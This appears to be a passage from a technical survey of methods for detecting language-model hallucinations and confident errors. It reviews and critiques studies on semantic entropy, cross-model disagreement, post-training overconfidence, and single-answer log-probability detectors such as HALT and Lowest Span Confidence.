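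Detection was much worse when errors were self-consistent than when they varied between samples. Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.36–0.54, and that of average log-probability fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63. An AUROC below 0.5 is to be expected for semantic entropy here, because self-consistent errors score close to zero while some correct answers score higher.

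The measured frequency depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the only alternative. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would give the wrong answer 21% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and all 15 would give it 83% of the time. Some of these errors would therefore not have appeared in every sample at a higher temperature.

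Still, repeated errors are common at a temperature of 1 too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Roughly 70% of all its wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement.

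The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its repeated answers agreed less often, so their agreement was a better guide to correctness. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, because each has only three wrong options. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions. An exploratory check on three Claude models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence.

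Resampling is worst at detecting errors when the model's probabilities are highest. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that, for answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. More than 68% of the confident errors persisted through all ten samples. Entropy calculated from the final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, probably because ten samples will often miss an alternative with a probability of 0.03, while the model's probabilities include it directly.

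*Semantic Energy* (2025) computes its score from the logits, before the softmax converts them to probabilities. This score improved AUROC by more than 13% on average in cases where semantic entropy indicated confidence.

Semantic entropy also falls when one false claim follows another, the situation Focus was designed for. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. The averages cover only false claims. If entropy falls as much on true claims later in an answer, it may still rank false claims against true ones as well as it did earlier.

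### Models from different developers

A model may avoid an error that models more similar to each other share. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that noisy copies of one model are too alike to reveal its mistakes. They compare answers from five models of similar size from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

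Let $s_{\mathrm{own}}$ be the average similarity among one model's own answers, and $s_{\mathrm{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the ensemble. Then

$$u_{\mathrm{al}}=1-s_{\mathrm{own}},\qquad u_{\mathrm{total}}=1-s_{\mathrm{cross}},\qquad u_{\mathrm{ep}}=s_{\mathrm{own}}-s_{\mathrm{cross}}$$

If a model repeats one false answer, $s_{\mathrm{own}}$ is 1 and the aleatoric part is zero. If other models mostly give different answers, so that $s_{\mathrm{cross}}$ is only 0.3, the epistemic part is 0.7 and the error can be detected. If all the models repeat the same false answer, every term is zero and the error goes undetected.

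Comparing two answers from each of five models detected errors better than comparing ten answers from one model. Among the 5% of answers that varied least within a model, wrong ones had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. It generates no more text than ordinary resampling, but it requires running five models.

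A second model can also score the answer in one pass, without sampling. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model's perplexity on the answer detected errors on MMLU better than the first model's entropy for 12 of 15 model pairs.

A second model adds less when it shares more of the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made a self-consistent error. However, the Llama model is five times the size and probably answered many of these questions correctly, which would lower the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more overlap on multiple-choice questions, and more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on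 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information linked the two models.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much independence is worth. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

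If both error rates are 20% and the errors are independent, they coincide on 4% of false claims. This rises to 9.8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26.

Those correlations were the averages for same-family and different-family pairs in tests of 15 open models, where small classifiers judged each claim from a model's activations. Mixing families helped even less in those tests than in the example. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. In the example, halving both models' error rates at a correlation of 0.36 would reduce the share to 4.2%, so a more accurate second model is likely to help more than one chosen only for coming from a different developer.

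## Wrong answers given with high probability

If a model gives a false birthplace a probability of 0.99, no sensible probability threshold will flag the error, and the model will usually repeat it every time it is asked again. Researchers disagree about how probable an answer must be to count as confident, so it is hard to estimate how common such errors are. Even a well-calibrated model should make some confident errors.

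### Errors that good calibration allows

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 answers a probability of 95%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, about 500 of the answers are wrong, and these errors don't mean the probabilities are faulty. If 1,500 are wrong, the model is overconfident, and the extra 1,000 errors reflect miscalibration.

This division applies only to the group, not to any particular wrong answer. Lowering the overconfident model's 95% to 85% would make its probabilities accurate, but the same 1,500 answers would be wrong.

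Calibration also depends on the questions. A model can be well calibrated over a whole test because overconfidence about popular misconceptions cancels out underconfidence about other subjects.

According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave a raw confidence of 1.0, or complete certainty, on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and the larger GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Any errors among those answers are due to miscalibration, since a calibrated model is always right when its confidence is 1.0.

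### Questions the models had already answered correctly

A model may be confidently wrong because it learned something false. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tried to exclude that explanation by looking for confident errors on questions that the same model could answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with more varied prompts. Both papers used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They tested the base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Base models are only pretrained, while instruct models are trained further to follow instructions.

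The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the question after three worked examples and collect six answers, one by greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer only if all six match the reference exactly.
2. Ask again with a different introduction and look for a wrong greedy answer.
3. Measure how certain the model was of that wrong answer.

In *HACK*, the base models passed the first step on about 66% of the questions in TriviaQA and 32% of those in Natural Questions. For nearly all the other questions, the models gave no right answer in six attempts.

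A model can pass without being nearly certain, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 favours the most likely answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 and a single wrong answer has 0.2, the model passes about 74% of the time.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used two introductions for the second step. In one, the user asks in a childlike tone for help with a school project. The other, which includes deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that Bob only needs to pass. *HACK* added personas, instructions to be truthful, and 56 "realistic" prompts resembling ordinary requests.

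Even instructions to be truthful led to errors. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Depending on the model and prompt, models wrongly answered 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. The new wording may not explain all of these errors, because the second prompt also had only one worked example, while the first had three.

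To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had always got wrong. The difference supports distinguishing errors made despite having the knowledge from errors caused by lacking it, although most errors of both kinds remained.

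### How many of these errors were certain?

Both papers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and by semantic entropy over sampled answers. They then chose the threshold $T^*$ that best separated right answers from wrong ones:

$$T^*=\arg\min_t\,\bigl(W(t)+R(t)\bigr)$$

Here $W(t)$ is the number of wrong answers with a certainty score above $t$, and $R(t)$ is the number of right answers with a score below $t$. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural proportions, where wrong answers are rare, the threshold would have been lower and more wrong answers would have counted as certain.

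In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were above the threshold, depending on the model, prompts and measure. The table gives the average percentage over the realistic prompts for three of the models.

| Measure | Questions | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Gemma, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
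| Gap between top two | TriviaQA | 18.1 | 21.8 | 22.9 |
| Gap between top two | Natural Questions | 42.1 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 |

These percentages are shares of errors, so the shares of all answers are smaller. With realistic prompts, base Mistral got about 5% of its known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 17.6% of those errors were certain by the first measure. Errors that were certain therefore affected roughly 0.9% of the questions it could answer. On Natural Questions, they affected about 3.6%.

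An ordinary, imperfect detector would also produce percentages of this size. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.80, about 28% of the wrong answers would lie above the best threshold. The 9% to 43% range is good evidence that these measures miss many errors, but it doesn't show that errors made with high certainty are a separate kind of failure.

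Simhi and colleagues addressed this objection by checking whether the same high-certainty errors appeared with both the childlike and the Alice-Bob prompts. On TriviaQA, base Mistral's high-certainty errors overlapped by 28.2% under the first-token measure, compared with 5.1% for random sets of its errors. But an equally large set of its least certain errors overlapped by 22.6%, so the high-certainty errors were only slightly more repeatable. The difference was larger for instruct Mistral, at 36.5% for the most certain errors and 14.4% for the least certain.

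The threshold also counts some modest probabilities as certain. In one of the paper's examples, base Gemma gave an answer with a probability of only 0.31, although its semantic entropy was zero. The examples from instruct models had probabilities of 0.89 to 0.99. In one, Mistral was asked who published a Harry Potter book and instead named its author, J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99.

Two of the paper's six examples may not be errors. The 0.31 answer was "species richness", the standard term for the number of species in an area, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Gemma's instruct model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the original series.

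In a manual check for *HACK*, only one of forty answers labelled wrong was essentially correct. Still, such labelling errors probably affect the most certain answers more than the rest, because a correct answer missing from the reference is likely to have a high probability.

### Methods for avoiding these errors

Simhi and colleagues tested whether a system could avoid these errors by withholding answers with low certainty. They measured certainty with first-token probability, the average log-probability of sampled answers, and the share of sampled answers that differed. All three measures missed many of the errors, and the last missed the most. This was largely expected, since the errors were by definition the ones that looked certain.

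The comparison in *HACK* is more informative because it includes methods that do not use certainty. *HACK* reports the share of high-certainty errors that each method caught on questions whose answers the model knew. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer caught the smallest share, followed by certainty scores. Correctness probes did better, and a probe trained with extra examples of high-certainty errors did best, beating the existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points.

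Certainty scores detected errors in general well but were much worse at detecting errors the model made with high certainty. The ordinary probe did nearly as well on these high-certainty errors as on errors in general. A model's activations therefore seem to contain some information about these errors that its output probabilities do not. But the researchers describe the gain from their own probe as slight and the problem as unsolved.

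All the errors in both papers came from prompts chosen to produce them, so the rates may differ in everyday use. The models were also small, although certainty on wrong answers was about the same in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as in the 9-billion one.

### Why pretraining leaves errors

Errors are common even with ordinary prompts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce errors even if every training document were true. They show that a model that is bad at judging whether a text is valid must also make errors when writing text.

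Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. The training distribution $p$ contains only valid texts, and the model has learned a distribution $\hat p$. The judging task uses an equal mix of valid texts drawn from $p$ and errors drawn uniformly from $E$. The model acts as a judge by accepting every text to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. If it misjudges a share $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}}$ of them, then the probability that it writes an error is at least

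$$\mathrm{err}\ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability of the accepted texts under $p$ and under $\hat p$.

The proof is short. Let $A$ be the set of accepted texts. Half the test consists of errors and half of valid texts, so twice the misjudged share is the fraction of errors accepted plus the fraction of valid texts rejected:

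$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}}=\frac{|A\cap E|}{|E|}+\bigl(1-p(A)\bigr)$$

Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the first term is at most the probability that the model writes an accepted error. The second term is at most $1-\hat p(A)+\delta$, where $1-\hat p(A)$ is the probability that the model writes a rejected text. Rejected texts are either errors or valid texts, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$ because each has probability at most $1/|E|$. The two terms therefore sum to at most $\mathrm{err}+|V|/|E|+\delta$, which proves the result.

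A person's birthday, for example, can't be inferred from their name, so a model that hasn't seen the date in training can judge whether a proposed date is right no better than chance. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the ratio of valid answers to errors, $|V|/|E|$, is tiny. If the model states a date anyway, it will nearly always be wrong.

To estimate how many such facts a model has never seen, the paper counts those that appear exactly once in its training data. This relies on an old statistical result that the share of observations seen only once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

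The exact bound subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. If $\delta$ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this case is only about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, and pretraining encourages it. If $\delta$ were large, the model could reduce its training loss by raising or lowering the probability of all the accepted texts together. A model could avoid all errors, for example by answering a fixed list of questions and otherwise writing "I don't know". But where validity is hard to judge, the formula implies that any such model would have a large $\delta$, and so would not be calibrated in this sense.

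This argument explains why errors occur but not why they have high probabilities. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would give each date a probability of about 1/365, and this uncertainty should be visible in any uncertainty score. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Each answer was worded confidently, but comparing them would have revealed the model's uncertainty. High-probability errors more likely come from false text in the training data, which Kalai and colleagues note that base models can repeat.

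### Why later training makes models overconfident

Developers usually train a base model further so that it follows instructions and gives answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from admitting doubt. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

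They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $q$ exceeds $t$. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 points. For a target of 0.75, the paper states a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues support the argument with the list of tests; they do not train models under different scoring rules to test it. The argument also addresses only whether a model guesses, not whether it gives the guess a high probability, which a confident error requires.

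Training that rewards only right answers can raise the probability a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose that for some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another is right the other 40%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, sampling at those probabilities earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but always choosing the first answer earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 1, although that answer is still wrong 40% of the time.

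OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes curves, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, that compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but calibration was much worse after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested the change more widely, in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked trivia, factual and mathematics questions and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. They grouped the answers by meaning and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence, for example 70% if that group contained 35 of the 50 answers.

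Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Most miscalibrated instruct models were overconfident. Of the three versions of Mistral 7B tested, the base model and one trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third, which was then trained further with direct preference optimisation to favour the responses that raters prefer, was much less well calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also reports overconfidence in several further-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

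Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration by the pretraining loss. If the answers a model gave with 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would reduce its loss, so pretraining should already have made that change. The explanation requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. It can't do this when it works through a problem step by step, because the final answer depends on the working.

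Base models that worked step by step on mathematics were miscalibrated because they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often well under 100% of the samples gave it, so miscalibration does not always cause confident errors.

Among the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, first-token probabilities were much higher after later training. About 20% of base Mistral's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of instruct Mistral's had one of at least 0.9. *HACK* sets a separate threshold for each model, so its percentages obscure this difference.

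### When the right answer was also available

A model can give a wrong answer even though it also gave the right one a substantial probability. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how often this happens by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer $c$:

$$P_{\mathrm{mass}}(c)=\sum_{v\in S_c}P(v\mid x)$$

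Here $S_c$ is the set of those tokens and $x$ is the question. The sum can be high even when no single token has a high probability. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "St" had 0.115, and "C", which begins another accepted name, had 0.131. Together they had nearly 0.5, but the model chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most probable single token at 0.312.

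The researchers called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this sum was at least 0.2. They tested nine instruct models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Both percentages in the table are shares of each model's wrong answers. The last column counts only the commitment failures where the model's first token did not match the right answer.

| Instruct model | Wrong answers, of 3,000 | Commitment failures | Wrong first token |
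|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The paper presents the 16% to 47% range as its main result, but the last column is better evidence that the right answer was available. In the other commitment failures, the first token matched the right answer but the rest of the model's answer did not. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Lambert", the probability of "Adam" may have come entirely from "Adam Lambert". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the first token cannot show which name the probability came from.

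Labelling may also inflate the larger figures. The researchers marked an answer as wrong if it did not contain one of the accepted names. A correct answer in an unlisted form could therefore count as an error, and its first token would often match that of the right answer.

The average probability of a wrong first token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen instruct models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama instruct models. In base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. This agrees with the evidence that post-training makes models overconfident, and it suggests that the effect is stronger in larger models.

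These commitment failures are not the most confident errors, because if the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2, a wrong first token can have at most 0.8. A false birthplace given with a probability of 0.99 therefore cannot be one of them. The wrong token's log-probability would often have given some warning of these failures.

Yeom and colleagues conclude that right answers differ from wrong ones in how the model divides probability among different forms of the right answer. For Qwen3.5 9B, the most probable of these forms averaged 0.78 when the model was right and 0.26 when it chose a wrong first token. But the total probability on the right answer also differed. It must have averaged at least 0.78 when the model was right and, since the wrong token averaged 0.44, at most 0.56 when it was wrong. Much of the difference between 0.78 and 0.26 may be because the model gave the right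 answer more total probability when it was right.

The paper suggests adding up the probabilities of the different forms of each answer before choosing one. This would have corrected the cathedral example, but it would help less with the largest instruct models, because their probability for the right answer was usually concentrated on one form and a wrong token was still more probable.

### Does choosing more probable answers help?

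Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether a system should always look for the most probable answer, using open models of up to 8 billion parameters, eight decoding methods and six sets of questions. They compared the log-probability of the whole answer with its correctness in four ways.

| What varied | Did higher log-probability go with more right answers? |
|---|---|
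| The question | Usually, and most strongly in mathematics |
| A setting of one decoding method | About as often as not |
| The decoding method | Not reliably |
| Repeated answers to one question | On average no, except slightly in mathematics |

The positive result for different questions calls for some caution. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by log-probability and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers, so the correlation can be nearly perfect even if accuracy rises only from 50% in the lowest group to 60% in the highest. Base models were also an exception on a test of following instructions, where their more probable answers were wrong more often.

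Changing a decoding setting almost always produced more probable answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat ordinary sampling at a low temperature, even when the researchers chose the best setting for each method afterwards. Methods that search for the most probable complete answer often found answers that were more probable but less accurate.

The researchers sampled 32 responses to each question and correlated log-probability with correctness within each set. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on every test except the mathematics one. This is compatible with the positive result across questions if log-probability mainly reflects how hard a question is. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 28 of 32 attempts and a hard one in 6, and all its answers to the easy question are more probable than its answers to the hard one. Log-probability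 then separates the two questions well, even if it doesn't help identify which answers to either question are right.

The result also explains why giving more probable answers extra weight in a vote often did worse than counting each answer equally. Wan and colleagues had more success choosing the most probable of five chatbot replies, but they tested faithfulness to a supplied text, used much smaller models and divided the log-probability by length.

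Log-probability was more strongly related to correctness where models were more accurate. Across combinations of model, test and decoding method, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of that relationship was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for instruct models. Zenn and Geiping warn that a model trained on its own most probable answers to questions it often gets wrong could learn to repeat its mistakes.

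## Detecting errors from the log-probabilities of a single answer

Repeated sampling takes extra computation, and correctness probes need a model's internal activations, which commercial services rarely provide. Several detectors from 2026 need only the log-probabilities from a single answer. They measure where in the answer the model was uncertain, or how it divided probability among alternative tokens, because a mean log-probability hides both. Some reported gains are large, but the largest depend heavily on how the researchers set thresholds or decided which answers were wrong.

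### HALT

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, trained a small neural network to recognise hallucinations from log-probabilities alone, without seeing the words. The name stands for "Hallucination Assessment via Log-probs as Time series". The method has five steps:

1. At each position, record the log-probability of the token in the text and of the 19 most probable alternatives.
2. Calculate five more numbers: the average of those 20 log-probabilities, the rank of the chosen token, the entropy of all 20 tokens, the entropy of the alternatives alone, and a measure of sudden change. The last one takes the entropy of a two-way choice between the chosen token and its strongest rival, and subtracts the value at the previous position.
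3. Feed the resulting 25 numbers per token into a recurrent network, which reads the sequence in both directions so that later tokens can affect how it treats earlier ones.
4. Average the network's output over the 15% of positions where that output is strongest, so that a long stretch of ordinary text does not dilute a short error.
5. Convert the average into a probability that the answer contains a hallucination.

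The entropy of the alternatives adds information that the chosen token's log-probability lacks. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.9, so its log-probability is −0.11. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.1, the entropy of the alternatives is zero. If 19 alternatives share it equally, the entropy is 2.94 nats. The first case might be a choice between two specific names, and the second a position where many words would fit.

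The researchers tested HALT on a benchmark they call HUB, which sorts four existing collections of labelled answers into ten kinds of task. They trained HALT on about 60,000 answers from four of these kinds: chat, question answering, summaries and descriptions of data. They used the other six, which include mathematics and code, for testing, although validation examples from all ten influenced the choice of settings and threshold.

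Various models wrote the answers in HUB, so a proxy model, Llama 3.1 8B, calculated the log-probabilities for all of them. The main results therefore measure how improbable each answer was under Llama, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound answers, multiplied by 100. Lettuce detects hallucinations from the text and has about 30 times as many parameters as HALT. The text classifier also uses the text, but Shapiro and colleagues trained it on the same examples as HALT.

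| Task | Perplexity | Entropy of alternatives | Lettuce | Text classifier | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 28.3 | 43.4 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| Data descriptions | 39.2 | 39.2 | 83.4 | 60.1 | 72.9 |
| Summaries | 24.5 | 33.0 | 59.7 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Mathematics | 44.1 | 61.6 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 72.7 |
| Code | 43.1 | 66.7 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 47.7 |
| World knowledge | 44.5 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 52.8 | 76.9 |
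| All ten tasks pooled | 34.0 | 42.9 | 64.0 | 61.9 | 67.0 |

HALT's lead over the text classifier is the best evidence for the method, because both were trained on the same examples. Lettuce was trained only on RAGTruth, so its poor results on mathematics and code are unsurprising. On code, the entropy of the alternatives, which requires no training, beat HALT by 19 points.

Perplexity looks worse in the table than it is. Its score of 34.0 is close to the 32.7 from giving every answer the same label, and well below the 50.7 from guessing randomly in proportion to the labels. The single threshold used for all ten tasks evidently put nearly every answer on the same side. AUROC needs no threshold, and on RAGTruth it was 0.630 for perplexity, 0.663 for the entropy of the alternatives, 0.707 for HALT and 0.826 for Lettuce. HALT led perplexity there by 40 points in macro-F1 but by less than 8 in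 AUROC.

The same problem affects the evidence that the order of the tokens matters. Two classifiers that used only summary statistics scored 0.430 and 0.418 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.670 for HALT's recurrent network. But both classifiers did worse than random guessing, so they had failed to adapt to new tasks, and the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much information a summary loses. The number of log-probabilities used per position had a smaller effect. HALT scored 0.593 with one, 0.658 with ten and 0.670 with 20.

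Shapiro and colleagues also tested HALT on answers that Llama 3.1 8B had generated itself. On SQuAD, HALT had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.65 for a version of SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT did better on XSum's news summaries (0.68 versus 0.59) and much better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions (0.91 versus 0.65).

A HALT detector trained on one model's log-probabilities works poorly on another's. The Llama detector's score fell from 0.670 to 0.540 on log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, and the Qwen detector's score fell from 0.627 to 0.51 on Llama's, about the level of random guessing. Training a new detector for each model works better. Detectors trained this way for eight models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, using nearly the same settings, scored between 0.593 and 0.670. Training takes only minutes on one graphics card, but a company that replaces its model would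 have to repeat it.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

HALT needs thousands of labelled answers. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a simpler score that compares an answer's token entropies with those of answers known to be sound. They pool the entropies of all tokens in the sound answers and define $F_0(z)$ as the share of them that are no higher than $z$. If $\bar h$ is the new answer's mean entropy and $h_{\max}$ its highest, the Calibrated Entropy Score is

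$$\mathrm{CES}=\sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\,F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose an answer has a mean entropy of 0.3 nats and a maximum of 2.0. If 75% of the reference tokens have an entropy at or below 0.3 and 98% at or below 2.0, the score is √(0.75 × 0.98), or 0.86. A higher score makes an answer more suspect. A second answer with the same mean but a maximum at the 90th percentile would score 0.82.

The maximum can add little for long answers. The highest of 100 entropies drawn at random from the reference distribution will, on average, be at about the 99th percentile. The second factor is then close to 1 for both true and false answers, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the mean.

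The measured gains are correspondingly small. Villani and colleagues ran ten models on eight question sets and give detailed results for two, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. In those 16 comparisons, the score beat length-normalised entropy ten times and lost six times. The largest gain in AUROC was 0.021 and the average was about 0.005, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.06. They calculated AUROC on the same answers that supplied the reference distribution, but this probably didn't matter much, because a version that pooled all the answers without labels did equally well.

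They argue that the shape of the entropy distribution contains a signal beyond its mean. After they removed the difference in means, the entropies of true and false answers still differed significantly in all 80 combinations of model and question set. But with thousands of pooled tokens, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so this result doesn't show that the difference helps to classify a single answer.

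The paper also offers an error guarantee, which assumes that the entropies in a sound answer are independent draws from one distribution. For an answer of $m$ tokens and a vocabulary of $d$, the chance of a false alarm is then at most

$$\exp\left(\frac{-2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\log d)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average entropy in sound answers and $\mu$ is the higher mean entropy that sets the threshold. With 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000 and a threshold half a nat above the average, the guarantee is only that false alarms will affect no more than 70% of sound answers. Calculating entropy from the top 20 tokens replaces $d$ with 20 and lowers the limit to 0.4%. If the threshold is only a tenth of a nat above the average, the limit rises again to 80%.

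Token entropies in real answers are not independent, since an answer to an obscure question may be uncertain throughout. Villani and colleagues measured the correlation between neighbouring entropies and concluded that the independence assumption holds approximately. Their proof that the test eventually catches every false answer also requires that false answers can reach higher entropies than any sound answer, which is not true of confident errors.

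### Lowest Span Confidence

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, look for the least confident pair of neighbouring words. They first average the token probabilities within each word, which gives $q_k$ for word $k$. The score is

$$-\log\min_k\frac{q_k+q_{k+1}}{2}$$

It needs no training and no alternatives, only the probability of each token in the answer.

An invented sentence shows how this differs from a mean or a minimum. Suppose each word is one token and the date is wrong.

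| Word | Remarkably, | the | bridge | opened | in | March | 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average with the next word | 0.495 | 0.925 | 0.850 | 0.875 | 0.575 | 0.225 | |

The mean log-probability is −0.95, which does not identify any particular word. The minimum is at "Remarkably", an unusual but harmless opening. The pair with the lowest average probability is "March 1931", at 0.225, which gives a score of 1.49. That pair is the error, so the pair score locates it correctly in this example.

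Averaging over pairs of words can also hide an error in a single word. If the model had given "March" a probability of 0.95 and "1931" only 0.05, their average would be 0.50, and the lowest-scoring pair would be "Remarkably, the". A pair that includes one very probable word can never score much below 0.5, however improbable the other word is. Snel and Oh found that entropy mostly exposes the first token of an error, and averaging would dilute the signal from many such errors.

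On RAGTruth, the arithmetic average had an AUROC of 0.587, while the geometric and harmonic averages, which stay low if either word in a pair is improbable, were below 0.39. Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because long answers contain many pairs and isolated improbable words dominate the geometric and harmonic averages.

Two answers from RAGTruth show an error the score detects and one it misses. The first answer claimed that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War, but the source text described India opposing American involvement. The pair with the lowest confidence was "opposed Indian", and the score placed the answer at the 99.9th percentile, while perplexity placed it at the 39.5th. The second answer gave oven instructions for hard-boiled eggs, but its source did not mention an oven. Both scores placed it at the 1st percentile, among the least suspicious answers.

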